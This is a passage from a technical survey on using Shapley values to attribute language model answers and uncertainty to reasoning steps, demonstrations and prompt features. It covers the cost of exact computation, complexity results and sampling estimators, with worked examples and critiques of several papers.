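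| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Written order only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average over orders with step 1 before step 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

As with duplicate demonstrations, leave-one-out gives the figure of 96 no credit, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the copies. Without step 2, step 1 would have a share of 1.3 bits, so a single restatement cuts its share by more than half. With ten copies, each would get about 0.11 bits. A developer who ranks steps by their shares could therefore overlook a result because the model repeated it often, so they should add up the shares of steps that state the same result.

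Some methods split credit equally by design. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) treats whole sampled answers as the players and, during training, divides the credit for a line of reasoning equally among the answers that follow it.

The last two rules in the table are examples of *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which let the analyst give some orders of joining more weight than others. They give up symmetry but keep the other axioms, so step 1 gets all the credit for the figure it introduced. The analyst has to specify which players come before which, as the documentation for the *shapr* software package (2025) explains. A trace always has a written order that the analyst can use, but that order also ranks steps that don't depend on each other. The ordinary Shapley value is suited to finding which text supports the answer, and the asymmetric version to finding where the information first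 appeared.

A separate test can identify the repetition. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) compares each step with all the earlier ones. It splits their information about the answer into what both contain, what only one contains, and what emerges only when the two are combined. A step that only repeats earlier ones has no information of its own and adds none when combined with them. The test would therefore mark step 2 as redundant, but not step 1. On traces with labelled redundant steps, the method was over 10 percentage points more accurate than baselines based on text similarity or information gain.

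### An early experiment with numbers in a trace

A 2023 experiment used Shapley values to study how GPT-4 and older models relied on the numbers in their reasoning traces. It first changed one random number by up to 3 in each of GPT-4's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, deleted everything after that number and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 33%. On problems that GPT-4 could solve only with written reasoning, its figure was 65%. This doesn't establish that the models ignored the traces, because they may have noticed the wrong number and corrected it.

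When a number appears several times, changing one copy can also fail to show that the model depends on it, because the model may use the value that most of the copies still have. The author therefore computed Shapley values, with the earlier numbers as players and the log-probability of a later number as v, and replaced absent numbers with underscores. The shares showed familiar patterns, such as a "3" that depended heavily on the "23 − 20" before it.

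For each later number, the author then set negative shares to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. This made models easier to compare, but the shares no longer summed to the change in log-probability, and the results no longer showed which earlier numbers made a later one less likely.

The experiment also measured the entropy of the rescaled shares, which shows how widely the credit is spread among the earlier numbers. This differs from the entropy of the model's answers, because a model can be certain of its answer and still draw on many numbers. For one example, the entropy of the shares averaged 0.80 nats for the oldest model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to equal shares among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 numbers. These averages suggest that stronger models depend on more of the earlier numbers, but they come from only one example.

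### Mathematical expressions in demonstrations

In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) also study written reasoning, but their players are mathematical expressions in the demonstrations, not steps in the model's own trace. To evaluate a coalition, they delete the expressions outside it and keep all the other words. They prefer expressions to tokens because there are fewer expressions than tokens, and an expression such as "48/6 = 8" keeps its meaning in different contexts.

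The method estimates the shares by sampling coalitions separately for each size. For each expression, it draws up to m coalitions with no other expressions, up to m with one other, and so on. It averages the marginal contributions within each size and then across sizes. This matches the Shapley formula, which gives each size a total weight of 1/n when there are n expressions. In a test with eight expressions, the error was 62% with m = 5, 45% with m = 15 and 12% with m = 25. It fell to zero at m = 35, where the method covers every coalition. Eight expressions have only 256 coalitions, and the method evaluates almost all of them at m = 25, so this test doesn't show that accurate estimates need far fewer evaluations than the exact calculation.

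The value function is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens if the answer is correct, and zero if it is wrong. As printed, this formula gives wrong answers higher scores than correct ones, because log-probabilities are never positive. For example, if a correct answer has an average of −0.1, an expression that turned a wrong answer into that correct one would make a marginal contribution of −0.1. The paper also calls the quantity "logits", which are raw scores that can be positive, so the code may have used a different quantity.

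Xin and colleagues then count how many expressions in a demonstration have a positive average share, and compare this count with the accuracy it produces. They test three models on five mathematics datasets, with one, two or four demonstrations in the prompt.

| Model | Correlation of accuracy with positive shares | With sum of shares | With number of expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
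| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The count of positive shares has the highest average correlation, but its correlation in individual tests ranged from −0.63 to 0.82, and each test used only 13 to 35 demonstrations or sets of demonstrations. For LLaMA 2 with one demonstration on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counting all the expressions did equally well, with a correlation of 0.76. The sum's low correlation is surprising because, by efficiency, the sum is the total effect of the expressions on v, so it should follow accuracy fairly closely if v measures performance. The sign problem in the formula could be one reason it doesn't.

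The shares did help predict the effect of editing an expression. Xin and colleagues removed expressions, replaced them with dots, or introduced errors into them. Accuracy was almost always lower after they edited the highest-ranked expression than after they made the same edit to the lowest-ranked one.

### Fitting equations to the steps

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trace every step of a model's output, not only its answer, to the text before it. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and the output into units such as sentences. It deletes one unit at a time, runs the remaining text through the model and records the average log-probability per token of each later unit. The model doesn't generate new text, so one run gives scores for all the later units. A prompt with 5 units and an output with 40 need 45 runs, plus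 one for the original text if its probabilities are not already available.

AttriCoT then fits a linear equation for each output unit:

log-probability of unit t = constant + Σ b(s, t) × present(s),

where the sum runs over the earlier units, present(s) is 1 if unit s is in the text and 0 if not, and b(s, t) is the score of unit s. With the default design, the regression adds nothing to leave-one-out. Each coefficient is simply the fall in log-probability when unit s is missing, apart from an optional penalty that shrinks the coefficients. In the pen example, steps 1 and 2 could therefore both score close to zero. A second design also deletes random pairs of units, which can reveal that two steps are redundant, but a linear equation has no term for an interaction between them.

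To test the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how far the later unit's log-probability fell. They used four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of an attention-masking method, and 41% to 131% better than the best result from asking a language model to rank the units. Deleting pairs of units as well as single units improved the results by only about 1%. Masking was slightly better for one model on a set of logic puzzles.

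This test favours AttriCoT because it uses the same operation and the same quantity as the method. A high score means the ranking predicts the effect of deleting text, but it doesn't establish that the model would have reached a different answer if it had never written a given step.

### Resampling from a step onward

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, address that question by regenerating the trace. They selected ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, averaging 144 sentences per trace. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, discarding those in which the new sentence meant much the same as the original. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the answer distributions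 with and without it.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gets 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13, it switches to converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer of 19. In the regenerated traces, accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13.

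Stopping the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer takes less compute, but this misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has only started the conversion at that point and can't yet use its result. Across the 20 traces, forced answers gave the highest scores to calculations, whereas regeneration gave higher scores to sentences that make plans or express doubt. The worked example with the pens used forced answers, so its shares would also miss the importance of steps whose results come later.

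Bogdan and colleagues also masked sentences by blocking all attention to them, and measured the effect on each later sentence. These effects had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those measured by regeneration, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because masking measures direct effects and regeneration also includes indirect ones.

Each sentence's importance score comes from its own comparison, so the scores are not shares of a total. A KL divergence also doesn't show whether the model became more or less certain. The scores are noisy when few of the 100 new sentences differ in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues add that their method doesn't fully handle cases where several parts of a trace are each enough to produce a later sentence, a limitation that matters for repeated steps.

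### Dividing the entropy of the answer

None of these methods divides the model's uncertainty about its answer:

| Method | Players or units | How they become absent | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 experiment | Numbers in the trace | Underscores replace them | Log-probability of a later number, divided by Shapley values |
| Xin and colleagues | Expressions in demonstrations | Deletion | Log-probability of correct answers, divided by Shapley values |
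| Shah | Steps of an agent's run | Resampling | Probability of failure, divided by Shapley values |
| Wei and colleagues | Parts of the prompt and output | Deletion | Log-probability of each later unit, fitted by a linear equation |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Sentences in the trace | Regeneration | Change in the answer distribution, not divided |

No 2026 work appears to use Shapley values to divide the entropy of an answer among the steps of the model's own trace. *SPRM* (2026) uses a related rule, the Aumann-Shapley value, to divide the reward for the final outcome among steps. Two other papers measure entropy at each step, but not uncertainty about the answer. *ETR* (2026) uses the entropy of the next token after each step, and *InfoDensity* (2026) averages the entropy of the tokens within a step.

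The closest match is *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a step's effect as the drop in answer entropy when the step is added to those written before it. These drops add up to the total reduction over the trace, so they satisfy efficiency. They are the marginal contributions for a single ordering of the steps, as in the "written order only" row of the pen example, where a restatement gets zero.

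Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also prove that a fall in entropy need not mean progress towards a correct answer, since a step can make a model more certain of a wrong one. In tests of 16 models on four benchmarks, falling entropy was not a reliable sign of progress in models that had only been pretrained. The link was generally stronger after training on worked solutions or reasoning tasks, but could weaken on problems too hard for the model.

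In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) divide the information that a trace provides about the answer between two groups of steps. They first count the information from the steps that logically support the answer, then whatever the remaining steps add. A large second part was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, and it suggests that the model relies on something its stated argument doesn't explain. This method also uses only one order of joining, and it doesn't give each step its own share.

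A full Shapley division of answer entropy would need a rule for steps that state the result. If step 3 of the pen example were "96 − 30 = 66", it would remove all 2.0 bits of entropy by itself. Its share would be 1.33 bits, and steps 1 and 2 would get 0.33 each, even though the model needed the 96 to write step 3. An analyst could limit the players to steps before the model settles on an answer. Bogdan and colleagues similarly exclude sentences after the point where over 98% of continuations agree.

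Some steps would probably have negative shares. Lee and colleagues avoid negative shares for phrases by averaging over possible clarifications, but a trace contains only one version of each step. A sentence such as "Wait, let me check that" can make a settled answer uncertain again, and a negative share would correctly reflect this even if the check later prevents a mistake.

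## What exact computation costs

The pen example has three reasoning steps as players, so computing its exact Shapley values takes eight coalition evaluations. Each extra player doubles that number, because every existing coalition can include the new player or leave it out. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten players can form 1,024 coalitions, far fewer than the 3.6 million orders in which they can join.

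The number of evaluations stays at 2ⁿ only if the analyst stores each result. One player's Shapley value uses the value of every coalition once, either as v(S ∪ {i}) or as v(S), so a program that recomputes these values for each player makes n × 2ⁿ evaluations. With stored results, the remaining arithmetic takes little compute. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies Shapley values to bank forecasts, adds that running evaluations in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the number needed.

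The time for each evaluation depends on v. One model call may be enough if v is the log-probability of a known answer, while an entropy might need ten sampled answers. For a method like that of Li and colleagues, each evaluation means training a model and generating up to 24,016 responses, almost all of them for calibration. The table allows an hour for each of these evaluations, with 20 minutes for training and 40 minutes for generating responses at ten per second. All times in the table assume that results are stored and reused.

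| Players | Evaluations, stored | Evaluations, not stored | Time with one call each | Time with ten calls each | Time with retraining and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 3 seconds | 32 seconds | 32 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 43 days |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 21 million | 29 hours | 12 days | 120 years |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 32 billion | 3.4 years | 34 years | 122,000 years |

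Faster hardware helps less than it might seem to. A thousandfold increase in speed makes room for only ten more players.

### Why there is no general shortcut

An analyst who can only query v one coalition at a time must query every coalition to compute the shares exactly, unless they already know how the values of different coalitions are related. Each coalition's value enters every player's share with a non-zero weight, so a different value for even one skipped coalition would change all the shares.

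*On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) describes a game whose structure makes Shapley values easy to calculate. The players are cities joined by highways, and a coalition's value is the total income from the highways between its members. A city's Shapley value is half the total income from the highways that reach it. Thirty cities have at most 435 highways, so the calculation needs at most 435 highway incomes instead of about a billion coalition values.

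This works because only pairs of cities have any synergy, and the Shapley value splits each pair's synergy equally between the two. Demonstrations A, B and C in the earlier example likewise have no synergy together beyond that of their pairs. An analyst who knew this in advance could have skipped running the full prompt, but nobody knows it in advance for a real model.

Deng and Papadimitriou also prove that the calculation is hard for weighted majority games. In these games each player has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than half of all the votes and 0 otherwise. Suppose four players have 1, 2, 3 and 4 votes, and a fifth has 1. The fifth player changes the result only by joining a coalition with exactly 5 votes, of which there are two (1 + 4 and 2 + 3). Each adds 1/30 to the fifth player's Shapley value, which is therefore 1/15. Anyone who can compute the Shapley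 value can thus count the ways of choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total. That counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it could also be used to quickly count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists do not expect such a method to exist.

The proof concerns methods that work for every weighted majority game, and many individual games are easy to solve. If all n players have the same number of votes, each has a Shapley value of 1/n by symmetry. If the votes are small whole numbers, a program can count the coalitions of each size and vote total without listing them. Coverage of a test question is also worth either 0 or 1, but training examples have no known vote counts, so this counting method can't be used for them.

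SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, uses the average prediction given the features in S as its value function. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when features are independent, computing these Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average prediction over all inputs.

One half of the proof follows from efficiency. The shares sum to the actual prediction minus the average prediction, so subtracting their sum from the actual prediction gives the average. For the other half, suppose each feature is fixed at its actual value with some probability, such as 30%, and otherwise drawn at random. The average prediction is then the average of v over random coalitions. Repeating this with different probabilities gives enough equations to find the total value of all coalitions of each size. Doing so once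 with a given feature present and once with it absent gives the totals needed to compute that feature's Shapley value.

The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and random forests, but #P-hard for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations. When features depend on one another, the Shapley calculation can be hard even for a model that simply outputs one of its inputs.

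These SHAP results apply to value functions that average over many possible inputs. Removing demonstrations from a prompt requires no such average, so the obstacle to exact computation is the number of coalitions.

### The four variants of llmSHAP

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares four ways of attributing a language model's answer to parts of the prompt. The test prompts list a patient's symptoms and ask which disease is most likely. The symptoms are the players, and v(S) is the similarity in meaning between the answer to a prompt with only the symptoms in S and the answer to the full prompt. The shares therefore explain the answer rather than the model's uncertainty, but an uncertainty measure that needs one call per coalition would take the same amount of computation.

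Two of the four variants use the full Shapley formula, one storing each result for reuse and the other calling the model again every time. The third is leave-one-out. The fourth moves a window of w neighbouring features along the list, for example symptoms 1 to 3 and then 2 to 4. It computes Shapley values within each window while keeping all features outside it in the prompt, then averages each feature's values over the windows that contain it. The table uses a window of three, as in the experiments.

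| Variant | Model calls | With 4 features | With 10 features | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, not stored | n × 2ⁿ | 64 | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored | 2ⁿ | 16 | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | 2ʷ(n − w + 1) | 16 | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 5 | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

The sliding-window formula applies when the program stores results only within each window. Storing them across windows would require fewer prompts because the windows overlap. With ten features, only 36 of the 64 prompts are distinct.

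The timing tests used prompts with 4 to 10 symptoms, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and two runs for each number of symptoms. Running time grew exponentially for both full Shapley variants and roughly linearly for the other two, as expected from the call counts. The sliding window became slightly faster as the number of symptoms approached 10, probably because of network delays and differences in answer length.

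Naudot and colleagues also measured how closely the three variants that need less computation matched the unstored Shapley values. The stored version was the most consistent across different numbers of symptoms, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the sliding window was in between. They used cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of the scores but ignores their overall scale. Scores that were all double the correct values would count as a perfect match, so the test can miss violations of the efficiency property.

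### Why fresh outputs break efficiency

With two players, the Shapley values are

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

φ(B) = ½[v(B) − v(none)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(A)].

When we add these, v(A) and v(B) cancel, leaving v(A, B) − v(none). This works only if v(A) is the same number in both lines. If the program calls the model again for the second line, decoding noise can produce a different number.

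Suppose v(none) is 0, v(B) is 0.4 and v(A, B) is 1 on every run, while v(A) varies from run to run and averages 0.6. The program gets 0.7 for v(A) in the first line and 0.5 in the second.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected values | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Fresh outputs (0.7, then 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Stored output (0.7 both times) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two draws of v(A) have the same average over many runs, so their difference averages zero and the expected shares sum to 1. In a single run, the two draws rarely cancel exactly.

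In this example, each share is off by 0.05 whether or not the output is stored, and storing it only makes the errors cancel in the sum. In general, each player's share uses one output per coalition in either version, so its noise is equally large. The unstored version therefore makes n times as many calls without improving any share. Those calls would be better used to query each coalition n times and store the average, which reduces the typical error by a factor of √n and preserves efficiency. Naudot and colleagues note that repeated sampling alone does not restore efficiency, which is true only if the program resamples the average each time it needs v(S).

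The "yes" entries for symmetry and null player are also weaker than they look, because they apply to the observed outputs. A symptom gets zero if adding it never changed any measured value. When outputs are random, a symptom that has no effect on the model will still appear to change some values, so it will usually get a small non-zero share, even in the stored version. Naudot and colleagues warn that storage can make a model seem less random than it is in use.

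### Checking the sliding-window counterexample

To prove that the sliding window violates efficiency and symmetry, Naudot and colleagues use a game with four features, a, b, c and d, and a window of two. The coalitions {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1, all four features together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Features a and c are interchangeable, so symmetry requires their shares to be equal.

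The published calculation treats the features outside each window as absent, although the algorithm keeps them in the prompt. For the window {a, b}, the algorithm starts with c and d present. Adding a or b alone leaves the value at 0, and adding both raises it to 2, so each gets 1 instead of the published ½. The window {b, c} also gives 1 to each feature. For {c, d}, the starting coalition {a, b} is worth 1, adding either feature alone lowers the value to 0, and adding both raises it to 2, so each gets ½. Averaging over the windows gives the corrected scores:

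| Feature | Published calculation | Algorithm as written | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| c | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| d | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 5/4 | 13/4 | 2 |

Both violations remain. The scores sum to 3.25 instead of 2, so the sum is now too large, where before it was too small. The scores of a and c still differ.

Because the sliding window keeps all features outside it present, it also shares a weakness with leave-one-out. With a window of three, symptoms 1 and 8 are never absent together. If they are duplicates and either one is enough for the answer, both get a score of zero. Each would get a positive score if they were listed next to each other, so the scores depend on the order of the list.

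### Using fewer players

The simplest way to make exact computation feasible is to choose larger units. *Shapley in Context* (2026) attributes a language model's risk score for a company to the headings in the risk section of its annual report. Large US companies use about five headings on average, so 32 evaluations are enough. But the section averages 13.5 pages, so each heading's value covers nearly three pages of text and can't identify the sentence responsible. Exact computation is also feasible for the few phrases that ShaQ marks in a question.

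Researchers sometimes sample when they could compute exact values. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) tests how adjectives in a prompt affect models' answers. Its main experiment has 100 features, which requires sampling. The follow-up experiments have only five features, which form 32 possible coalitions, yet they use 100 sampled coalitions per question. Evaluating every coalition three times would have taken 96 calls. As the number of players grows, sampling eventually takes fewer calls than exact computation.

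Exact computation may be impractical even with few players if each coalition requires training a model. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) value nine sources of preference data, which consist of pairs of better and worse responses. Training a model on every nonempty coalition would take 511 runs. They instead train nine models, one per source, and record how much each source changes the log-probability of a given response. To score that response for a coalition, they add the changes from its members to the original model's log-probability. This lets them evaluate all 512 coalitions without further training.

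Adding the changes is exact only if training reaches its theoretical optimum and processes the sources one after another, each time using the latest model as the reference. In tests on four models, the difference between the reconstructed scores and those of models trained on the coalitions was at most twice the difference between repeated training runs. Like influence functions, the method also changes the cooperative game, because it counts a second copy of a source as much as the first. It can only score existing responses, so an analyst could use it to compute the entropy over a fixed list of answers but not to sample new answers for an uncertainty set.

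### Replacing the model with nearest neighbours

*TokenShapley* computes exact values for hundreds of tokens by replacing the language model with a much simpler one. It stores each token in a context passage along with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a token in the model's response, it finds the K stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the text before the response token. These K tokens then vote on what the response token should be. A coalition is worth 1 if its vote produces the actual response token and 0 otherwise.

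When K = 1, a coalition's value depends only on its most similar token. Suppose the passage has three tokens, and in order of similarity the first matches the response, the second doesn't, and the third does. The third token affects the value only if it joins before the other two, which happens in a third of the orders, so its share is 1/3. The second token lowers the value only if it joins after the third and before the first, so its share is −1/6. The first token's share is 5/6, and the shares sum to 1. A simple formula gives the shares for any number of tokens, in time proportional to that number. For larger K, the time grows with the square of the number of tokens if the program rounds the similarity weights. This method resembles the fast one for majority games with small numbers of votes.

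The experiments use K = 1 and consider only the ten most similar tokens. This is a further approximation, because the eleventh token could have a share of up to 1/11 in the full game.

The values are exact for the nearest-neighbour model, which may not depend on the same text as the language model. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the passage that supports each answer, the method found that passage 92.5% of the time for Llama 3 8B, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal states. But the marked passage may not be the text that the model used.

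A test on news summaries comes closer to measuring the language model's own dependence on the text. It removes the highest-ranked sentences and records how far the log-probability of the original summary falls. For Llama 3 8B, it fell by 1.01 with TokenShapley. With ContextCite, which fits a linear equation to the language model's responses to random deletions, it fell by 0.88 using 8 deletions and 1.38 using 64. The test favours ContextCite, which optimises this quantity directly, but the result also suggests that the nearest-neighbour model misses some of what the language model depends on. The mismatch between the two models may be larger for demonstrations, since KNN-Shapley performed poorly in the tests by Song and colleagues.

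### Grouping coalitions with equal value

Exact computation is also practical when many coalitions have the same value and the analyst knows which ones. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the players are variables in a causal graph and v(S) is the expected outcome after an intervention sets the variables in S to chosen values. If every path from one variable to the outcome passes through variables that are already set, also setting that variable does not change the expected outcome.

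If the variables form a chain in which each affects only the next and only the final one affects the outcome, a coalition's value depends only on which of its members comes latest in the chain. A chain of 30 variables has just 31 different coalition values, including that of the empty coalition, instead of about a billion. If every variable affects the outcome directly, all 2ⁿ coalitions of n variables can have different values.

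The algorithm uses the graph to sort coalitions into classes of equal value without listing every coalition. It starts with the full set and removes one variable at a time, keeping only the largest coalition in each class. It then evaluates v once per class and multiplies each value by a weight that accounts for every coalition in the class. The running time is proportional to the number of classes, which was often well below 2ⁿ on graphs learned from 156 tabular datasets. After one evaluation per class, only rounding error remained, while two general sampling methods were still inexact after twice as many evaluations.

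The method needs a correct causal graph, because a missing link would put coalitions with different values in the same class. The experiments assumed the learned graphs were correct, so they tested the calculation but not the accuracy of the graphs.

There is little room for this kind of grouping in a reasoning trace. In the pen example, the eight coalitions have only four different values, but the analyst learns this only by evaluating them. The graph doesn't show which coalitions share a value, because a language model can use every earlier step when it writes the answer. Without further knowledge of the model, the analyst has to link each step directly to the answer in the graph, which puts every coalition in a class of its own.

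## Estimating Shapley values by sampling

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate and no known structure links their values, an analyst can estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of orders or coalitions.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages a player's marginal contributions over randomly drawn orders instead of all possible orders. Mann and Shapley had used this idea for voting games, and Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, applied it to cooperative games in general. The method has four steps:

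1. Compute v(no players).
2. Draw an order of the players at random, with every order equally likely.
3. Add the players one at a time in that order, compute v after each addition, and credit the new player with the change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for M orders and average each player's credits.

Each order takes n evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every player. The estimates are unbiased because every order is equally likely, so a player's expected contribution in a random order is its Shapley value.

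As in the earlier table of joining orders, the contributions within each order sum to v(all players) − v(no players). Suppose we sample the orders A, B, C and C, A, B for demonstrations A, B and C. A contributes 0.8 bits both times, B contributes 0.3 and 0.2, and C contributes −0.3 and −0.2. The estimates are 0.80, 0.25 and −0.25, while the exact values are 0.70, 0.35 and −0.25. Both sets sum to 0.8, so a correct sum does not show that the individual shares are accurate. The sum also stays correct under decoding noise if the program uses each output for both neighbouring players, which avoids the problem that Naudot and colleagues found with fresh outputs.

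### The margin of error

Castro, Gómez and Tejada based their margin of error on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many samples approximately follows a normal distribution. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that nobody knows how good the approximation is for a finite sample from an unknown game. They use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which holds for any number of orders. If a player's contributions all lie in an interval of width r, then

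P(|estimate − φ(i)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Mε² / r²).

This covers one player. The probability that at least one of n estimates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The rule holds even though all the estimates come from the same orders. Setting the sum equal to δ, the acceptable probability of a miss, gives

M = r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²), or equivalently ε = r √[ln(2n/δ) / (2M)].

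If v lies between 0 and 1, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r is 2. If adding a player can also never lower v, contributions lie between 0 and 1, so r halves to 1, which cuts the number of orders needed to a quarter. Chebyshev's inequality can also be used when only the range is known, but Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, notes that Hoeffding's inequality needs fewer orders whenever δ is 0.23 or less.

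The table shows what it takes to estimate every player's share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| Players | Orders (−1 to 1) | Evaluations (−1 to 1) | Orders (0 to 1) | Evaluations (0 to 1) | Evaluations for exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,794 | 47,940 | 1,199 | 11,990 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 5,118 | 76,770 | 1,280 | 19,200 | 32,768 |
| 17 | 5,218 | 88,706 | 1,305 | 22,185 | 131,072 |
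| 20 | 5,348 | 106,960 | 1,337 | 26,740 | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 5,673 | 170,190 | 1,419 | 42,570 | 1.07 billion |
| 100 | 6,636 | 663,600 | 1,659 | 165,900 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With ten players, sampling to this standard takes 47 times as many evaluations as the exact calculation. Sampling starts to take fewer evaluations at 17 players for the wider range and at 15 for the narrower one. Its advantage then grows quickly as players are added, because the number of orders to sample rises only with the logarithm of the number of players.

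These counts assume that the program recomputes v each time. Sampled orders often revisit the same coalitions, so *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) recommends storing the results. For ten reasoning steps, 256 random orders need 2,560 evaluations without storage but visit about 780 different coalitions on average. Evaluating the remaining 244 or so would give the exact values.

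A margin of 0.05 can also be too wide to be useful, such as when 100 training examples have an average share of 0.01. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) shows that, in the games it studies, a player's share shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n as the number of players n grows, so the margin has to shrink at least as fast. Cutting the margin from 0.05 to 0.005 takes 100 times as many orders, or about 66 million evaluations for 100 players with the wider range.

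### Using the observed spread

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a player's contributions are always at one end of the range or the other. In most games, contributions vary less. Suppose any one of ten training examples is enough for coverage. Each example contributes 1 when it joins first, which happens in a tenth of the orders, and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its contributions is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the averages are normally distributed, a margin of 0.05 for all ten players requires about 280 orders instead of 4,794.

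In practice the analyst has to estimate the variance from the same sample, and this can fail when large contributions are rare. If a player contributes 1 in one order out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest, a sample of 280 orders will miss that contribution about three-quarters of the time. The observed variance and the calculated margin are then both zero, even though the player's true share is above zero.

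*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) suggests doing a pilot run of 100 orders, finding the range of each player's contributions, and putting the largest range into Hoeffding's formula. A range of 0.5 instead of 2 would cut the number of orders needed by a factor of 16. But a pilot run can only underestimate the true range, so the result is useful for planning but isn't a strict bound.

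### Paired orders

Following each random order with its reverse can give more accurate estimates from the same number of evaluations. In the order A, B, C, the three demonstrations contribute 0.8, 0.3 and −0.3 bits. In the reverse order, they contribute 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2. Averaging the two orders gives the exact Shapley values of 0.70, 0.35 and −0.25. Any other order and its reverse give the same averages, because this game has synergy only between pairs of players. When two players overlap, the later one loses credit for the overlap, and reversing the order makes each of them the later one once.

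The coalitions in a reversed order are the complements of those in the original: after A has joined in the first order, the matching coalition in the second is {B, C}. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why complements help in general. In the formula for player i's share, a coalition that contains i and its complement have equal weights with opposite signs. The formula can therefore be written as

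φ(i) = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ],

where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. Only the difference between a coalition and its complement matters. Anything that raises both by the same amount has no effect on the shares, and pairing removes it from the estimate.

Pairing each order with its reverse doesn't always help. Suppose three training examples are available and any two are enough for coverage. Whichever example joins second gets all the credit, and the same example is second in the reverse order, so the extra evaluations add no information. *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019) searches for the best way to pair orders in a given game, and still finds that pairing does much better than simple random sampling in some settings and poorly in others. In tests with 10,000 evaluations, Fumagalli and colleagues found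 their method more accurate with pairing on every dataset.

### Sampling by coalition size

Stratified sampling, which Xin and colleagues used for mathematical expressions, estimates a player's average contribution separately for each coalition size and then averages the results. It helps when contributions depend mainly on how many players are already in the coalition. In the game where any one of ten examples is enough, an example contributes 1 to the empty coalition and 0 to every other, so one sample per size gives its exact Shapley value of 0.1. If ten random orders are sampled instead, a given example has a 35% chance of never joining first, which makes its estimate zero.

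*Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* also takes more samples from the coalition sizes where contributions vary most. It reports average gains of around 30% over simple sampling, and more than 80% at best. However, the contributions no longer come from complete orders, so the estimated shares may not sum to the total.

### Fitting an equation to the coalitions

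KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the shares by regression. It approximates v with a linear equation,

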